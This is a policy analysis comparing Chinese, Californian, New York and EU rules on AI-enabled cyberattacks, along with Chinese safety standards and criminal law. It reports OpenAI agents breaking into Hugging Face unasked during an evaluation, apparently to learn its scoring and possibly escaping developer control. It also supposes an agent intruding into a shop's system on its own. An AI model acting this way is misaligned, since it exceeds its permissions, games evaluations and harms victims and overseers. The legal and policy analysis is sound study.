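SB 53 probably would not cover the campaign. People who choose the targets and approve the main steps appear to exercise meaningful oversight, even if AI does the rest. It would also be hard to show a loss of more than $1 billion without evidence of what the attackers took and how they used it. Stolen data could count as a loss because SB 53 defines "property" to include intangible property, but the owner of copied files still has the originals.

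The EU's definition fits the campaign best, because the campaign had many targets and automated much of a complex operation. A lower barrier to entry matters little to a state-sponsored group if it already has skilled hackers, as it may, but the Code also covers help that makes an attack's impact significantly greater. Company policies may be weaker on such groups. The Frontier Model Forum notes that these policies generally focus on beginners and do not set thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, even though those attackers may be able to do the greatest harm.

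#### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI had set them. Nobody had asked them to do this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the evaluation was scored.

Version 3.0's entry on autonomous attacks fits this case almost exactly. Version 1.0's cyberattack entry fits poorly because its heading refers to abuse, and no person abused the agents. The relevant part of version 1.0 is its separate warning about AI that escapes human control.

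The incident meets the conduct test in SB 53. The agents carried out a cyberattack, apparently without meaningful human supervision, and may also have evaded their developer's control. But no public account suggests that the incident caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and New York uses the same test, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Investigators would need evidence that the agents deceived OpenAI and that this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, and breaking out of a test environment does not prove either.

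Even when a model's escape is too small to report, SB 53 could still affect what the developer does next. The law requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets round oversight. After one escape, a developer could hardly treat a more damaging one as unforeseeable, so the duty to assess the risk of a future catastrophe can apply.

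Under the EU Code, the case fits the categories of loss of control and, less closely, cyber offence. If the break-in caused enough harm, it would also be a serious cybersecurity breach, which the company would have to report within five days. In a real case, it might be unclear whether the AI Act applied to the model at all, especially if the company had not released it.

#### The ransomware attack

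In the last case, a criminal gang uses a frontier model to find a flaw in popular accounting software and write ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. The gang picks the companies to attack, monitors the attack and negotiates the ransoms. The attack causes more than $1 billion in damage.

Both cyber entries in version 1.0 would apply, since the gang exploits a vulnerability and hits a wide range of targets. So would version 3.0's misuse entry. Yet the Framework treats this attack much like the phishing campaign. The $1 billion loss does not trigger an additional test, a report or a delay in releasing the next model.

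Under the California and New York definitions, the amount of damage is enough only if it consists of damage to or loss of property. Lawyers could argue over whether lost sales and the cost of hiring security experts count. The case fails regardless, because the American definition includes extortion only when a model commits it without meaningful human oversight, and the gang supervised this attack.

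The opposite result could follow if the ransomware contained an AI agent that escaped the gang's control and began choosing its own victims. The attack might then meet the oversight test, provided that the agent counted as a frontier model and the other conditions held. The developer might have to report a critical safety incident, even though the victims would have suffered the same kind of loss and the gang would be just as guilty.

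This difference does not matter under the EU Code. If the model significantly helped the gang carry out a large and sophisticated attack, the provider was required to assess that risk before release. It would have five days to report once it suspected that its model was involved, or two if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. A provider that released an open-weight model might never learn that its model was involved.

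### Are the categories equivalent?

The practical question is whether governments and companies can treat "AI-enabled cyberattacks" in the Framework as equivalent to the Western categories. People who want more cooperation have good reasons to try. TC260 states in the introduction to version 1.0 that it drafted the document partly to promote consensus among governments, international organisations and companies. The CAC's announcement of version 2.0, as translated by Geopolitechs, also refers to cooperation on AI safety under multilateral mechanisms.

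Chinese scholars have developed the case for cooperation in more detail. In March 2026, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a collection of essays on the misuse of AI by non-state actors such as terrorists and criminal groups. It followed discussions in Munich with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation organisation.

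Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, writes that countries broadly agree that AI-enabled cyberattacks and disinformation are near-term risks, that attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons are less likely but extremely severe, and that humans must always keep meaningful control. She argues that AI greatly reduces the expertise needed for complex cyberattacks, which is close to the wording of both the EU and version 3.0. She goes further than the Framework in proposing to decide which capabilities developers can release openly and which need extra controls, and to test, before releasing an open-weight model, how non-experts might misuse it.

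Qi Haotian of Peking University suggests that China and the United States start with narrow problems, such as AI-assisted intrusions into critical infrastructure, financial systems and medical networks. The two countries could adopt similar safeguards in parallel, hold limited technical exchanges and discuss scenarios through unofficial channels, without first agreeing on political values. Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at the Tsinghua centre, thinks the two governments could agree on a short list of red lines and then take it to other countries. He accepts that nuclear non-proliferation rules are a poor model, because AI is commercial, widely available and easy to copy.

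These proposals do not require identical legal definitions. Two governments can warn each other about a gang that uses AI to attack hospitals even if only one of them calls the attack catastrophic. The Framework's breadth helps here because it covers all four cases above, so an official can share a warning without waiting for the damage to pass $1 billion.

The focus on non-state actors also makes cooperation easier, but it leaves out some of the hardest cases. The campaign that Anthropic reported would not belong on the agenda if its attribution to a state-sponsored group is correct. Even if the attribution is wrong, the two governments would have to agree that it was wrong before they could discuss the campaign as a crime by private hackers. Lu Chuanying, another contributor, warns that non-state groups could exploit the difficulty of tracing AI output to stage false-flag operations, in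 which they make an attack look like someone else's work.

The contributors to the collection do not all use the term "non-state actors" in the same way. Most of the essays use it for terrorists, criminals and hackers, but Li Qiang of China University of Political Science and Law also includes companies, universities and non-governmental organisations. His definition therefore covers OpenAI, although the company did not set out to attack Hugging Face.

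#### The case against equating them

Under SB 53, a developer can decide whether it must report an incident by checking whether its model passed the compute threshold, whether anyone supervised the attack and whether the damage exceeded $1 billion. Some answers will be disputed, but if the incident meets the criteria, the developer must report it by a deadline. The Framework offers only advice for the cyber risks it lists. Chinese law can separately require reports or punish hackers, but a developer cannot tell from the Framework's cyber entries when a reporting duty begins.

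The Framework's breadth makes it useful for sharing warnings but less suitable for deciding when to delay a model. A rule requiring developers to delay any model that could make cyberattacks more efficient would apply to almost every model that can write code. A regulator would have to ignore most of these cases or choose a threshold, which TC260 has not supplied.

The American and European texts also leave much of this open, and their thresholds are not precise. The EU Code has no damage figure, and both the Code and SB 53 let companies set their own levels of dangerous capability. According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies have not agreed on how much help to an attacker is "significant".

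The texts still differ in what they require of companies. A large developer in California has to publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, and it can face a penalty if it misleads the public about whether it has done so. An EU signatory has to justify its risk levels and apply them before release. Both can choose a bad threshold, but they must have one. Companies are free to ignore China's Framework, so it does not oblige them to set a threshold.

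The texts also differ on what makes an attack serious. Xiao notes that experts are divided over whether to judge AI risks by the actor's intentions or by the wider effects, and the texts combine these approaches to different degrees. Version 1.0's cyberattack entry focuses on abuse by a person, while the American laws require very large effects and, for cyberattacks, the absence of human oversight. They therefore rank the ransomware attack and the Hugging Face intrusion differently, and using a shared phrase such as "AI-enabled cyberattack" does not resolve the difference.

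Hong Yanqing told China Daily that version 2.0 brings China closer to international norms, but his more specific examples were content labelling and governance guidelines. Those examples have little bearing on how much help with hacking a model must be able to provide before its release should be blocked.

The Chinese and Western categories are similar enough for governments to exchange warnings about attacks, but a company cannot assume that following the Framework satisfies American or European law. SB 53 leaves some room for the categories to converge. It requires large developers to describe how they take national and international standards into account, and it requires California's technology department to consider international thresholds when it reviews whom the law should cover. TC260 could contribute to such standards, but it would first have to state which cyber capabilities are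 too dangerous, how to test for them and what a developer should do if a model has them.

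## The technical standards that followed

TC260 could define dangerous cyber capabilities, and the tests for them, in a technical standard. Since version 1.0, TC260 has published a plan for AI safety standards, drafted a method of grading AI applications, set up a working group on AI safety and proposed a series of standards for agents. A national standard on generative AI services is already in force, and the CAC's registration process makes it matter in practice. Public accounts of this work describe no limit on how much a model may help someone attack a computer.

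### The standards plan of January 2025

Four months after version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 released a draft AI Safety Standards System (V1.0), which lays out existing and future standards but sets no requirements for companies. SESEC (2025) reports that TC260 took comments on the draft from 26 January to 21 February 2025, and that an annex matches the standards system to the inherent and application risks in version 1.0 of the framework.

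By SESEC's count, TC260 had by then published 12 recommended national standards, one technical document and three guidelines on AI security. It was working on six more recommended standards, one mandatory standard and one guideline. These total 24, matching the number of current and future standards that AI Safety in China (2025) gives for the plan. Many of the 12 published standards probably predate version 1.0, since four months is very little time to write a national standard. The national standard on generative AI services took eleven months from its first public draft to publication.

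According to AI Safety in China, the plan includes both approved and unfinished standards on cyberattack misuse, the most direct sign that TC260 has pursued the risk beyond the Framework. But the newsletter does not name the standards or describe their requirements, and a standard can be listed beside a risk without doing much to address it, as in the cyberattack row of version 1.0's countermeasure table.

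TC260 also planned standards on loss of control, testing benchmarks, agents and safety guardrails. A guardrail standard could help against misuse, but the plan proposes a guide to building guardrails as a response to loss of control. According to the newsletter, it was unclear whether anyone was writing the guide.

AI Safety in China noted that by spring 2026, TC260 had not updated the plan to match version 2.0. Version 3.0 has appeared since. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has its own plan, which a separate committee published in draft in March 2025. It covers subjects including risk classification and agent safety, and aims to finish its standards in two to three years. These are industry standards, which rank below national ones.

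### The draft grading standard

Risk grading moved faster than the rest of the plan. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 called for organisations to help draft a grading standard. Its secretariat issued a draft on 15 July 2026, according to *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications (Draft for Comments)* (Mok, 2026). The draft is for developers and operators of AI applications.

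According to China Briefing, a company first classifies its application by the setting in which people use it, its level of intelligence and the kind of task it performs, such as generating content, supporting a decision or controlling something autonomously. The company then grades the application on five levels, based on how likely each risk is and how severe its effects would be.

The draft differs from version 2.0's method in two ways that affect cyberattacks. Scale of use is no longer one of the three factors, at least in China Briefing's summary, so a small company's coding agent would not automatically receive a lower grade for having few customers. Scale could still influence the estimate of severity, however. The draft also sets the overall level at the highest applicable grade. An agent that posed an extremely serious risk of cyber misuse would therefore be graded extremely serious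 overall, even if its other risks were low.

A company could still choose a lower level for the same agent if it thinks its customers are unlikely to attack anyone. An appendix lists risks in five domains, one of which is "cyber systems", but China Briefing does not give the individual entries. That heading could cover attacks on an AI application, attacks that people carry out with one, or both.

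The levels currently carry no heavier filing, assessment or licensing duties, but China Briefing expects them to support such duties in future. In July 2026, TC260 called for participants to write security documents for finance, healthcare and broadcasting. A general-purpose coding agent does not belong to any of these sectors, although someone could use one to attack all three.

The consultation's end date is unclear. China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method* (2026) both give a deadline of 13 September 2027, which would allow 14 months for comments. A deadline of 13 September 2026 would have allowed exactly 60 days, so the year may be a mistake. In either case, the latest published text is a draft.

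### WG9 and the agent standards

On 20 March 2026, TC260 announced a working group on AI safety, WG9. A group on emerging technologies had previously handled most of this work alongside subjects such as quantum computing. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs WG9. AI Safety in China reports that its vice-chairs come from CNCERT/CC, CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre that evaluates information security. The group therefore has plenty of expertise in cybercrime and network defence.

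TC260's AI safety priorities for 2026, published on 4 April, do not include cyber misuse by name. They are:

- grading the security of AI applications;
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is;
- services that imitate human company;
- agent safety;
- safety guardrails; and
- data security and personal information.

Guardrails and grading could both help counter the use of AI for cyberattacks, depending on what the drafters include. At WG9's first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating risks from the most advanced, or "frontier", models.

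Agents have received the most detailed attention so far. The spread of OpenClaw led TC260 to draft a practice guide on installing, configuring, using and removing it safely. TC260 published a 90-page report on agents in general later in the spring. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) counts 11 threats in the report, mostly operational ones such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. The countermeasures include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

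The report proposes eight standards, six of them for the next one to two years. A basic security framework for agents comes first on the list, which also includes security testing, connections between agents, cooperation among several agents and the grading of agent applications. Concordia AI, which publishes the newsletter, has since joined WG9, so it has some part in the work it describes.

Like the controls on agents in version 3.0, these proposals address agents acting on their own better than people misusing them. A testing standard could cover misuse if it included tests of whether agents refuse orders to attack. The newsletter does not say whether TC260 intends this.

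TC260 has also drafted a practice guide on secure interaction between AI agents. Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements* (2026) lists a consultation period from 29 July to 12 August.

| Item | Latest known status | Coverage of cyber misuse |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Standards System | Draft, January 2025 | Lists standards on it; their content is unclear |
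| Grading standard | Draft, July 2026 | "Cyber systems" is a risk domain; details unclear |
| WG9 | At work since March 2026 | Not a named priority |
| OpenClaw practice guide | Draft, spring 2026 | Mainly protects the agent's users |
| Eight agent standards | Proposed, spring 2026 | Mainly operational risks |
| Agent interaction guide | Draft; consultation ended August 2026 | Unclear |

### The standard on generative AI services

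GB/T 45654-2025 has progressed further than any of these drafts. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China published it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. CNCERT/CC, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and the security companies Qihoo and Topsec helped to draft it. CSET has translated it into English.

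It applies to companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public. According to its introduction, it is mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society. That aim explains much of what follows, because a service can be very good at finding software flaws without being useful for political agitation.

#### Tests of training data and outputs

A provider has to sample every source of training data, such as a website or an open dataset, before collecting from it. If more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not collect from that source. The provider checks again after collection and may not train on data from a source that fails. It then filters all the remaining data.

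An appendix describes how to test the results:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type of data | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type of data | 98% acceptable |
| Model outputs, checked by people and again by software | 1,000 questions each time | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
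| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The provider builds the banks of test questions. The output bank must have at least 2,000 questions, and the provider should update it every month. The two refusal banks need at least 500 questions each. The last test discourages a provider from passing the others with a model that refuses everything. Its questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, so a model cannot refuse all political questions either.

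#### The 31 risks

An output is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks in GB/T 45654's other appendix, which fall into five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, beliefs, gender, age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, disclosure of trade secrets |
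| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy |
| Failure in services with higher safety needs | 2 | Inaccurate or unhelpful medical information |

The list omits malicious code, phishing, software vulnerabilities and cyberattacks. A provider could place them under a broader entry, most obviously "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations," and an attack tool for use against a power grid might count as endangering national security. But nothing requires the provider to read the entries that way or to write any questions about malicious code.

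Even a provider that did so could pass with a model that helps attackers. Suppose it uses the "other content" entry only for malicious code and writes the minimum of 50 questions for it, in a bank of 2,000. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. If the model answered all of those with working malicious code and made no other mistakes, about 97.5 per cent of its outputs would be acceptable, above the pass mark of 90 per cent.

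The refusal test is stricter, but a model could also pass it while answering every question on malicious code. With 20 such questions in a bank of 500, a sample of 300 would contain about 12. A model that answered all 12 and refused the other 288 would have a refusal rate of 96 per cent and pass. Every failure counts equally towards the pass mark, so a program that could shut down a hospital counts for no more than an insult about someone's age. This is a poor way to detect a rare and very harmful ability, though it may be a reasonable way to measure the general quality of a chatbot's answers.

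#### Security clauses

Most of the security requirements in GB/T 45654 protect the model and the service. Providers have to look for backdoors, audit the software they build with, and separate the training environment from the one that serves customers. They must also monitor inputs for injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks, in which the customer targets the model itself.

A clause on user accounts requires providers to check what users type and to announce that they will take measures, such as suspending service, against people who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy information. This is firmer than version 1.0's advice to reserve a contractual right to end the service. The clause could stop a customer who keeps asking for ransomware, but only if the provider treats such requests as illegal information. The provider also decides how many attempts to allow.

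### The missing passage on malware

The standard grew out of a TC260 technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), which did mention malicious code. In the general provisions, TC260 told service providers to pay attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, behaviour that the Framework later included under loss of control. It also told them to focus on the possible use of generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

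The first draft of the national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024), dropped the passage and replaced the general provisions with an overview of the standard's purpose. The overview mentions cybersecurity, data security and personal information, but not malware, weapons, deception or self-replication. The final text also omits those last four subjects.

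Losing the passage mattered less in practice than it might seem, because TC260 had put it in chapter 4 and the safety assessment that providers had to complete covered only chapters 5 to 8. A provider could therefore submit a complete assessment without mentioning malware. The drafts don't include a reason for removing the passage when the document became a national standard. The drafters may have removed it because "pay attention" is hard to test, or equally because they planned to deal with misuse in another standard.

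The passage was removed in May 2024, four months before version 1.0 listed AI-enabled cyberattacks as a risk. The final standard came out seven months after version 1.0, which makes the omission more striking because the drafters had time to put malicious code back. The drafters included CNCERT/CC, which later organised version 2.0.

Other changes loosened the rules on handling abusive users. TC260 had called for measures such as suspending users after three consecutive illegal or unhealthy inputs, or five in a day. The national standard leaves the number to the provider. It also drops the requirement that companies building on another provider's foundation model choose one that has completed filing. But it adds the checks for backdoors and new rules for models that run on a user's own device.

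### How filing gives the standard force

GB/T 45654 is a recommended standard, so a company may in principle ignore it, but filing makes that difficult. Article 17 of the 2023 interim measures requires a security assessment, and SESEC (2024) explains that TC260-003 set a clear standard for that assessment.

Under the procedure TC260 described, a provider could assess itself or hire another organisation to do so. The assessment recorded each provision as met, not met or not applicable, with evidence attached. If the provider used a different safeguard, it had to show that the safeguard worked equally well. In a self-assessment, the provider's legal representative and the people responsible for safety and legal compliance signed the report, which the provider submitted with its filing.

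The national standard has taken over this role, since its introduction says it supports filing, testing and evaluation. A company that wants to launch a public chatbot therefore has a strong reason to follow the standard, even though no law makes it mandatory. China Briefing reports that companies had registered more than 700 generative AI models with the CAC by the end of 2025, and another 48 services followed in March 2026. Consultants reportedly charge between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan to prepare a filing. State-owned companies may also ask for compliance with a recommended standard in their tenders before any law requires it.

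CSET is more doubtful in its introduction to the translation, questioning how far the authorities can enforce the stricter requirements when competition is fierce and Chinese companies release new models so quickly. The number of filings does not settle this, because it shows how many companies completed the process, not how carefully anyone checked their answers.

For cyber misuse, the assessment's content is a bigger limitation than its enforcement. GB/T 45654 does not require providers to test for malicious code, however strictly it is enforced, although the CAC could ask for more than the standard contains. The standard may also exclude companies that only publish a model's parameters for download, because it defines a generative AI service as one for the public.

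### Labelling as a contrast

The authorities treated the labelling of AI-generated content very differently. In September 2025, official measures requiring companies to label such content took effect, along with a mandatory national standard that sets out how to do so. Because the standard is mandatory, it is binding without a filing process.

Labelling also went from a voluntary guideline to a mandatory standard in about two years. GB/T 45654 cites an earlier TC260 practice guideline on labelling the output of generative AI services, and the guideline's number dates it to 2023. Version 1.0 recommended labels in September 2024. Early in 2025, SESEC counted one mandatory AI security standard in preparation, which was probably the labelling standard, though SESEC did not name it.

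By contrast, malicious code went from a short warning in a technical document to no mention in the national standard over the same period. This may be partly for practical reasons. An inspector can check whether a video has a label, and a company can add one without making its product less useful, but it is much harder to decide whether a piece of code is malicious. Labelling also fits the focus on online content in China's other binding AI rules.

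### Roadmap or diplomacy?

Sheehan and Singer read the Framework as a roadmap that gives Chinese officials ideas for standards and other regulatory tools. They see its international role as leading by example, since it lays no groundwork for a particular agreement between governments. They reject the view that the Framework is mainly diplomacy. A weaker version of that view is that it declares officials' concerns without committing anyone to act.

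One way to test these readings is to ask which standards the Framework actually set in motion.

| Subject | Before the relevant version | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Practice guideline, 2023 | Mandatory standard and measures in force, September 2025 |
| Generative AI services | Technical document and draft standard, 2024 | Recommended standard in force, November 2025 |
| Grading method | Only a general proposal in version 1.0 | Call for drafters ten days after version 2.0; draft ten months later |
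| Agents | TC260 report and proposed standards, spring 2026 | Appendix in version 3.0, September 2026 |
| Malicious code | Warning in technical document, February 2024 | No entry in the 2025 national standard |

TC260 was already working on standards for labelling and generative AI services before the Framework existed, though version 1.0 may have given both projects more support. Sheehan and Singer cite the labelling standards as evidence that the Framework had begun to turn into binding rules, but this early start weakens the connection. Standards work on agents also came before version 3.0, so the Framework looks more like a record of work in progress than a plan for it.

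Grading is much better evidence that the framework serves as a roadmap. Version 2.0 set out a grading method, TC260 asked for drafters within ten days, and a draft standard followed. A document meant mainly for foreign diplomats would not need a domestic drafting team so soon.

The Framework's diplomatic language is weak evidence against this. SESEC reports that TC260 developed the standards plan in response to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which the Framework also cites. Yet the plan is a technical list for people who write Chinese standards, so official documents can evidently cite the initiative whatever their audience. Diplomacy and domestic standard-setting can also overlap, as when Zhou Bowen suggested at WG9's first meeting that countries recognise each other's test results.

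The Framework as a whole can therefore be read as a roadmap for standards, but that does not mean every risk it lists will get one. For cyber misuse, "declaration" is so far the better description. The Framework has included the risk since September 2024, but the national standard where it most obviously belonged does not mention it. It is too early to say the same about version 3.0's entry on autonomous attacks, which is only a few weeks old, since even the grading standard took ten months to reach a draft. The main reason for caution about the "declaration" description is the set of standards on cyberattack misuse that AI Safety in China found in the 2025 plan. If one of them requires providers to test whether a model will help an attacker, the Framework's cyber entries have had more effect than the better-known standards suggest.

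## Cybersecurity Law, criminal law and incident reporting

Chinese law already forbids cyberattacks and makes no exception for attackers who use AI. The Cybersecurity Law bans people from breaking into networks or supplying tools to do so, and the Criminal Law adds prison terms for serious cases. Legislators wrote most of these rules before chatbots could produce malicious code. The rules apply clearly to a human attacker, but it is harder to hold a developer liable because their model helped, and liability usually depends on what the developer knew.

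### The ban on attacks and attack tools

Article 29 is the central provision in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), an English translation of the current text. It forbids everyone to:

- intrude into other people's networks, disrupt them or steal their data;
- provide programs or tools "specifically used" for such activities; or
- give technical support, advertising, payment services or other help to people they know are carrying them out.

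Only the last ban mentions knowledge, so someone who sells a program made for stealing passwords can break the second ban without knowing who will use the program.

Article 66 sets the penalties for violations that are not crimes. The police can detain a person for up to five days and add a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $7,400 to $74,000). In more serious cases, the detention lasts five to fifteen days and the fine can reach 1 million yuan. A company pays a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan, and the employees responsible face the same penalties as other individuals. Offenders also cannot work in cybersecurity management or key network posts for five years after a police penalty, or for life after a criminal one.

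Some of the law's other duties could apply to an AI company. Under Article 24, providers of network products and services who discover "security defects, vulnerabilities, or other risks" must fix them, inform users and report to the authorities. A prompt that reliably gets a chatbot to write ransomware might count as such a risk, although the article better fits flaws that endanger the product's own users. Article 50 requires app download services to stop serving users who they know are distributing malicious programs. A site that hosts open-weight models might have this duty if a model counts as application software. Article 23 requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. These logs could help investigators trace an attacker, but the requirement does not clearly cover the text of chatbot conversations.

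### Offences in the Criminal Law

The main offences are in Articles 285 to 287 of the Criminal Law. *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2015) contains the older provisions, and *Amendment VII to the Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2015) contains the later paragraphs on data theft and attack tools.

| Provision | Conduct | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
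| Art. 285, para. 1 | Intruding into systems used for state affairs, national defence or advanced science and technology | Up to 3 years |
| Art. 285, para. 2 | Taking data from other systems or illegally controlling them | Up to 3 years if serious; 3 to 7 years if extremely serious |
| Art. 285, para. 3 | Supplying specialised intrusion tools, or supplying any program to someone known to be committing these crimes | As in para. 2 |
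| Art. 286 | Disrupting systems, destroying data or spreading destructive programs, with serious consequences | Up to 5 years; at least 5 years if especially serious |
| Art. 286-1 | Refusing to carry out network security duties after an official order, with serious results | Up to 3 years |
| Art. 287-2 | Knowingly helping others to commit crimes through a network | Up to 3 years if serious |

Courts can impose criminal detention, a shorter form of custody, in place of the lower prison terms. Amendment IX of 2015 extended liability under Article 285 to organisations, including companies.

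In 2011, China's highest court and its highest prosecution office set out what makes a case serious under the second paragraph of Article 285. The thresholds in DigiChina's *Interpretation Concerning Applicable Law in Handling Criminal Cases* (2011) include stealing ten sets of login details for online financial services, controlling 20 computers, or causing losses of 10,000 yuan, any of which is enough. At five times these amounts, the case becomes extremely serious, according to a translation by CBL Translations. The loss threshold is about $1,500, far below the one in California's SB 53, which concerns the developer's duties rather than how severely a court can punish an attacker.

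### A worked example: exploit code from a public chatbot

Suppose a user tells a public chatbot that she is testing her own server and asks for a program that exploits a flaw in online shop software. The chatbot writes the program, and she uses it to steal the payment logins of 40 customers from somebody else's shop.

#### The user's liability

The user has committed the data theft offence in the second paragraph of Article 285. Prosecutors have to prove that she deliberately entered the system without permission and obtained the data, but not that she could have written the program herself or understood how it worked. Forty logins exceed the threshold of ten, so she could receive up to three years in prison. Sixty logins would be more than five times the threshold, and the range would be three to seven years. Breaking into a defence ministry's system would have been a crime even if she took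 nothing.

She could commit a second offence by passing the program on. Under the 2011 interpretation, a program is a specialised tool if it can get past a system's security and obtain data or take control without authorisation. Her exploit code appears to qualify, but so might some programs that security companies use to test clients' networks. It therefore matters a great deal why a program is used and whether the user has permission.

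An attacker's use of AI adds no separate charge. In September 2026, the Supreme People's Court told judges to severely punish those who intentionally use AI for crimes that endanger national security, infringe citizens' rights or disturb social order. The instruction appears in the court's *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), a set of 24 provisions that deals mostly with civil disputes. The instruction creates no new offence and sets no higher sentence for attacks that involve AI.

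#### The developer's criminal liability

Prosecutors could try to treat the chatbot as a specialised intrusion tool, but this would be difficult because most people use it for ordinary work. The exploit code fits that description better, but they would then have to show that the company intentionally "provided" the code when its model generated it. A company that knew nothing about the conversation would have a strong defence. A criminal who retrains an open-weight model to write intrusion programs and sells access to it would lack that defence, because the product is made for attacks. The existing offence can therefore apply to people who sell the "malicious models" that version 2.0 warned about.

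The other possibility is knowing assistance, under either the third paragraph of Article 285 or Article 287-2. National Law Review's *China Amends Criminal Law Related to Data Privacy and Cybersecurity* describes the latter as covering people who provide technical support "with clear knowledge" that someone is using a network to commit a crime. It is not settled how specific this knowledge has to be. A company may know any of the following:

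- that some of its many customers probably misuse the model;
- that one account keeps asking for programs to break into shops; or
- that the police have identified that account's owner as a hacker.

The first kind of knowledge is probably too general for a conviction, while the third would be hard for the company to explain away if it kept serving the customer. A 2019 judicial interpretation, listed in China Justice Observer's *Interpretation on Several Issues concerning the Application of Laws* (2019), helps with cases in between. It lets courts infer knowledge from circumstances, such as continuing after a regulator's warning or failing to act on a report, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

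Chinese scholars disagree with how courts have handled this question. In *网络空间中犯罪帮助行为的类型化*, Deng Jinting examined published first-instance judgments and found no clear standard for deciding what suppliers knew or what had to be proved about the later crime. Deng would let courts judge the supply of specialised intrusion tools on its own. For other tools, prosecutors would have to prove both the supplier's knowledge and that the recipient had acted unlawfully. A general-purpose chatbot fits much better among these other tools.

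Yu Gaizhi and Chen Bowen (2025), in *帮助信息网络犯罪活动罪的适用困境及其克服*, also find the knowledge requirement in Article 287-2 unclear, although use of the article has risen steadily in recent years. They propose sorting assistance by how closely it is connected with the crime, considering whether it was necessary and how much it contributed. Under that approach, providing a complete working exploit would count against a developer more than explaining the flaw in general terms.

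The knowledge requirement can put companies that monitor requests at a disadvantage. They will discover more suspicious customers than companies that don't, and may become liable if they continue to serve those customers. The requirement also means that open-weight developers are largely not liable when users run downloaded copies.

Article 286-1 could in theory close part of this gap. It makes it a crime for a provider to refuse a regulator's order to correct a breach of its existing security duties, if the refusal leads to serious results. But courts have rarely applied the article in its first ten years, and some scholars call it a "zombie clause", as Cheng Yiqiao (2026) notes in *论信息网络安全管理义务的刑法评价及类型化展开*. Article 286-1 also depends on other laws to define the duties, and none of them clearly requires a chatbot to refuse requests for exploit code. *大模型刑事风险的数据犯罪规制模式* finds it uncertain which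 existing offences fit large models and proposes a new offence of illegally processing data.

#### Civil claims

The shop could also sue the user and perhaps the developer. The Supreme People's Court tells judges to require proof of fault unless a statute provides otherwise. Judges should consider how people use the AI system, how autonomous it is, what precautions the developer took, what further precautions were technically possible, and how well the user could foresee and control the harm. In the example, the user planned the theft and lied about her purpose, so most of the fault is hers. The shop would have a better case against the developer if a cheap, well-known filter would have blocked the request.

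The court also asks judges to consider that developers of open and closed models differ in how far they can control the risks. Developers who supply open-source code modules free of charge and disclose their functions and security risks may be exempt from liability for what others do with them, according to Mondaq's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues AI Dispute Adjudication Guidance*. It is uncertain whether the exemption would also cover the parameters of an open-weight model.

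In November 2026, the National Data Administration published draft opinions that would give developers another defence. Under the draft, AI companies should take reasonable measures against generating illegal content, including content that endangers national security. etnet's *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026) reports that companies that do so could cite these measures as grounds for reducing or avoiding liability. As reported, the draft does not specify which measures are reasonable against requests for malicious code.

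#### If nobody ordered the attack

The result changes if the user only asks an agent to compare prices and the agent breaks into the shop's system by itself. The offences in Article 285 require intent, and an AI system cannot be a defendant. If neither the user nor the developer wanted or expected the intrusion, there may be nobody to convict under Chinese criminal law for the kind of autonomous attack that Version 3.0 describes. The shop could still bring a civil claim for carelessness, for example in giving the agent excessive permissions or isolating it poorly.

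### The 2025 amendment and its AI clause

The current article numbers come from the first amendment to the Cybersecurity Law since its adoption in 2016. According to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), officials consulted the public on changes in September 2022 and again in spring 2025. The National People's Congress Standing Committee passed the amendment on 28 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

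A new article on AI, Article 20, commits the state to supporting basic research, algorithms, training data resources and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and security supervision. Its second paragraph adds support for using AI to protect networks. According to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, legislators added the article after some Standing Committee members, local governments and members of the public asked for a response to the rapid development of AI.

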